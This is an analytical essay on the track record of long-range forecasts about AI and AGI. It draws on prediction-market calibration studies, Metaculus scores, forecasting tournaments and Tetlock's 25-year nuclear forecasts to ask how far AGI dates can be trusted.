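The Brier score more than tripled as the horizon lengthened, but miscalibration accounted for only about a twentieth of the score beyond 180 days. Correcting for discounting removed a fifth of that miscalibration and left the total almost unchanged. Most of the extra error came from the difficulty of the questions. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.25, and no correction to the forecasts can lower that score. The scores also make the markets look more accurate than they were, because the sample leaves out those where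 a favourite collapsed.

The critics are right that distant prices are less accurate, but bad pricing is a small part of the reason. Even a correct price can score poorly when the outcome is uncertain, and this applies to AGI too. If Kalshi's 44% were exactly right, its expected Brier score would be 0.246, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Paying traders interest or attracting more of them might make the 44% more trustworthy, but readers would still be unsure whether to expect the announcement before 2030.

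### Election markets and polls

The best evidence for long-range markets comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), as summarised by Maresca, compared its prices with 964 polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time, and it clearly beat the polls more than 100 days before the vote.

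That success came at a horizon where Intrade's prices were biased, but the two findings are compatible because a biased price can still be more accurate than a poll. A poll records how people would vote today, so it is a weak benchmark months before an election. Elections also have a known date, two main candidates and a long history of similar events, whereas someone trading on AGI has to estimate the date of something that has never happened.

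### Manifold and play money

Manifold's users have settled far more questions about AI, but the best analysis of their record by horizon has a serious flaw. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, Expertium (2026) checked the prices of resolved yes/no markets three days after they opened, halfway through, and three days before they ended. On average, prices overstated the chance of "Yes" by about 8 percentage points at the start, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near the end. Part of the early overstatement probably came from about 6,000 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved "Yes".

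Expertium also scored each group of markets against a forecaster who knew only how often that group resolved "Yes". A score of 0 means no better than that forecaster, and 1 means perfect. Markets that lasted about a year scored close to 0 a few days after opening. For 962 markets of all lengths tagged as technical AI timelines, the score rose from 0.16 just after opening to 0.63 near the end.

The analysis is flawed because Expertium selected and grouped markets by how long they lasted and how many traders they attracted, which nobody could have known at the start. A question such as "will this happen by 2030?" can resolve early if the answer is yes but stays open until the deadline if it is no, so sorting by duration partly sorts by outcome. When a commenter pointed this out, Expertium agreed and decided to withdraw the post. The broad pattern of prices becoming more accurate near the end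 is believable, but the exact figures are unreliable.

It is harder to say whether real money improves long-range prices. Calibration City combines more than 130,000 markets from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, according to its developer's description on the funding site Manifund. But the sites ask different questions, and the result can depend on which price the analyst uses. Suppose a well-calibrated market stays at 50% for half its life, then moves to 0% or 100% once the answer is known. Its average price is 25% or 75%, but the events that average 75% always happen, so averaging makes the market's prices look too close to 50%. A fair test would compare the sites on the same questions at the same horizons. Le makes this point about comparing markets with polls of forecasters, which include Metaculus.

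### Very few long contracts have settled

This evidence mostly covers horizons of days or months. Le's Kalshi data begin in July 2021 and the Polymarket data in March 2023, so hardly any trades can have been made more than four years before settlement. Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2030 still had over three and a half years to run in April 2026. The record for contracts that pay interest is even shorter. Maresca noted in February 2026 that no such contract lasting more than about a year and a half had yet settled.

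The long contracts that have settled are also unrepresentative, because a contract with a distant deadline can settle early only as "Yes". An analyst who looked only at settled markets would therefore conclude that traders had been too sceptical.

Evidence about the accuracy of long-dated contracts will accumulate slowly. To tell whether contracts priced at 15% pay out 15% of the time rather than 9%, an analyst would need roughly 140 unrelated contracts that had run their full course. A series of AGI contracts with successive deadlines provides little more evidence than one contract, because a single announcement would settle all the remaining ones at once.

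## How well forecasters have predicted AI

Too few AGI contracts have settled to show how accurate their prices are. The nearest substitute is the record of AI forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Most of these forecasts come from Metaculus and surveys, where nobody stakes money, so discounting cannot explain their errors.

### The 2023 dispute over Metaculus

In March 2023, a critic concluded from Metaculus' public track record that the site's AI forecasts were close to random. The community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 on all questions and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

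Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. Its own analysis covered all 152 resolved AI questions, of which 64 were yes/no and 88 asked for a number or a date. On the yes/no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. For the other 88, Metaculus treated each forecast as a series of yes/no forecasts ("will the value be below x?") and averaged their Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, while spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

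Metaculus also argued that a score of 0.207 does not necessarily mean the forecasts were poor, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts cannot achieve a low (good) score on very uncertain questions. In a simulation where each event had exactly the probability the community gave it, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

This refutes the claim that the forecasts were random, but the baselines are easy to beat. About 37% of the yes/no AI questions in the critic's sample resolved "Yes", so someone who knew that figure and always answered 37% would have scored 0.232.

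Scores averaged over a question's whole life are also weak evidence about distant forecasts. In 2023, Metaculus' track record gave these scores for the community prediction, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Time before resolution | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
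| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | none |

Community forecasts about AI made a year ahead were no more accurate than always forecasting 50%. But a single forecast of 90% for something that didn't happen has a Brier score of 0.81, which is enough to add 0.06 to an average over 13 questions. The weighted version of the community forecast scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions, which is an excellent score but just as sensitive to a single miss. Only eight questions on any subject had forecasts made five years ahead, and none were about AI, so neither side had evidence about forecasts as far ahead as the AGI questions.

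### Too slow or too fast?

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a set of AI questions that Metaculus ran as a tournament with cash prizes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased toward faster or slower progress. But AI systems improved faster than forecasters expected on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected. Some of those slower measures had little to do with AI, such as a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run physical simulations.

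The forecasts scored an average of 0.701 on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no better than spreading probability evenly. The average for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus was 2.17. These forecasts were worse than the site's usual ones despite the prizes, which should have helped if weak incentives were the main problem. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder or attracted less effort.

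Prieto found no sign that forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons. This is weak evidence about distant questions, because it comes from comparing questions that resolved less than a year after forecasting closed with questions that took about two years. The estimate is also imprecise. If Prieto measured the horizon in days, the margin of error includes the possibility that one extra year worsens the score by about 0.7 points, which is as large as the entire average score.

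The largest misses come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while AI experts gave 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. The four misses are closer to one miss than to four independent ones, because the same general improvement in language models was behind all of them.

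The same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. They also did not beat a formula that extended existing trends, even when the Institute combined their forecasts into a median.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

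| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
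| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks, but their forecasts were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already months old. The true starting figure was nearer $6.4 billion, but tripling even that would have given only about $19 billion, which was still too low.

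In 2026, AI again progressed faster than forecast. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, predicted AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. By early March, Cotra writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast already looked clearly too low. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the earlier trend had pointed to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

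The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts and superforecasters, known as LEAP, also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast the length of task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that the panel's experts had also given AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2030. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published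 a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, superforecasters most of all, but that doesn't mean their AGI dates are too late. Prieto cites a 2021 review of Metaculus' AI questions that found weak signs of forecasters expecting events too early. In 41 questions about when something would happen, forecasters had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the review, and only two had. In 2023, Metaculus users expected weak AGI by January 2026, but the question was still open months after that date.

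### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Evidence about much longer horizons has to come from other subjects. Old predictions are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found when it reviewed long-range forecasts. Even precise ones can become impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant statistics.

An exception is a set of forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, collected in 1988 and 1997. The 47 participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Once 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

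On nuclear weapons, specialists' Brier scores worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. A forecaster who knew the rate of nuclear declarations in advance, and gave every country that probability, would have scored 0.10 at 25 years. On average, specialists had given a 72% chance to the declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. On borders, specialists' scores worsened from 0.06 to 0.15, only a little better than the 0.17 for a forecaster who knew the rate in advance. Specialists also did no better on borders than participants from other fields.

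This result counts against any claim that long-range forecasting is hopeless. It also weakens the argument from incentives, because participants answered anonymously and spent only about a minute on each country. But all the declarations came from just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period was calm. A nuclear programme also leaves visible traces for years, and forecasters can learn from earlier cases what usually follows, whereas AGI has no precedent.

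### Why the AGI dates keep moving

The AGI questions have not settled, but their past forecasts can still be examined. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weak AGI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. The table adds later figures for both questions.

| Date of forecast | General AI median | Weak AGI median | Source |
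|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 2023 | | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | | October 2027 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | 2033 | | 80,000 Hours |
| June 2026 | | June 2028 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 | Metaculus |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | | Metaculus |

The median forecast for general AI shifted later by about three years, then returned to its original date. Earlier figures were no steadier. 80,000 Hours describes the median as 50 years away in 2020, or about 2070, but users who checked the question's chart in 2022 reported medians of 2032 for November 2020 and 2047 for October 2021.

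Good forecasts also change as news arrives, but we can test whether a yes/no forecast changes too much by comparing its movement with the fall in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). If a forecaster responds correctly to evidence, the two will be equal on average. When a forecast goes straight from 50% to 100%, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.25. When it goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50% and then to 100%, movement is 0.33 but uncertainty still falls by 0.25. A forecaster who regularly shows this kind of excess movement is reacting to noise.

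The March 2023 critic applied this test to the second half of the time each question was open. On AI questions, movement averaged 0.022, while uncertainty fell by an average of 0.014. Movement was therefore about 50% larger than it should have been, although the excess could have been due to chance.

By this measure, the recent swing in the forecast looks less dramatic. The implied chance of general AI by the end of 2030, interpolated from the published quartiles, fell from a little over half in February 2025 to roughly a third a year later, then rose back to a little over half. That is about 0.06 of movement with almost no fall in uncertainty. It looks somewhat like overreaction, but even an ideal forecaster would sometimes make such a reversal, and one question isn't enough to show whether forecasters overreacted.

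Some of the movement may come from new forecasters joining rather than earlier ones changing their minds. The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a large group of newcomers can shift it. In 2022, when the median for general AI fell by six years to 2036, the number of forecasters on the question rose by about a quarter in a month, from 284 to 354. Between February 2025 and December 2026 it rose from 1,499 to about 1,900.

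A fixed panel avoids this problem. LEAP twice asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These modest shifts reflect real changes of mind. Metaculus could show how much of its own swings came from changes of mind by publishing a separate median for users who had forecast throughout.

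### A test that nobody runs

Changes in how people read the criteria may also move the dates. The weak AGI question requires a system that could win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the contest's traditional final. Four judges each questioned four pairs of one program and one person, spending 25 minutes on each pair. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver, and none ever did. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest.

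Manifold's traders doubt whether anyone will stage a proper test, or build an AI to pass it, and those doubts therefore apply here too. For instance, a system that instantly recalled the population of Norway would reveal that it was an AI. The weak AGI question also allows no more than a handful of SAT papers in the system's training data, and developers seldom reveal what their data contain. An AI system could easily have the required abilities for years without meeting the written criteria.

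The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) had five forecasters, whose median prediction was July 2031, and it resolved as "ambiguous". Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026*, had 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. By December 2024 it had closed to forecasts but had not been resolved.

Small changes in the test can also shift forecasts. In October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the weak AGI question and May 2029 for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022). A user who decided that the weak AGI question required the tougher kind of test could move their forecast by about a year and a half without learning anything new about AI.

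Forecasters' track record also looks better than it is because analysts score only questions with a clear outcome, which leaves out those that end in disputes over wording. Questions about AGI are unusually likely to end in such disputes.

### Can short questions earn trust on AGI?

Tetlock's nuclear specialists are the best support for the idea that skill on short-range questions carries over to AGI, which Todd doubted. They forecast better than the other participants at five years and still did at 25, whereas specialists had no advantage on questions about borders at any horizon. Forecasters who do well on short-range questions about a subject may therefore also do well on long-range questions about it.

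The evidence on AI is less encouraging. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Among Epoch AI's 421 respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later. Ranking forecasters by their accuracy on short-term questions therefore did not help in choosing between their AGI dates.

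Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. One forecaster may believe that AI will score 90% on a programming test next year and transform the economy soon afterwards. Another may also expect the 90% but think the economic effects will take decades, because real jobs are longer and messier than tests. If AI does score 90%, both will have been right about the test, and the result won't settle their disagreement about the economy. Forecasters can do well on short-term questions by extending a trend line, but AGI forecasts also depend on a disputed judgment about how that trend leads to AGI, which hardly any settled question has tested.

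Definitions add to the difficulty. To count in LEAP's question, a system must be commercially available and outperform 90% of professionals, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when a majority of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. The experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their overall median is later, probably in the 2050s.

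That is more than 20 years after the Metaculus date, but the LEAP question sets a much higher bar for office work while requiring no robotics. Wording cannot explain every gap of this size. In October 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for a system that met criteria close to those of Metaculus' general AI question, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares this with Metaculus' forecast of 2040 from the same day, a 20-year difference on nearly the same question between two groups with good claims to forecasting skill.

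Feedback might eventually show which group to believe. Cotra could see within weeks that a one-year forecast was too low, but forecasters won't get such feedback on the AGI questions until those settle. Metaculus concedes that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

Questions with intermediate time horizons would help, and the 2022 tournament included some. The next group resolves in 2030, about when Metaculus now predicts AGI will arrive. The Institute plans to check then whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%.
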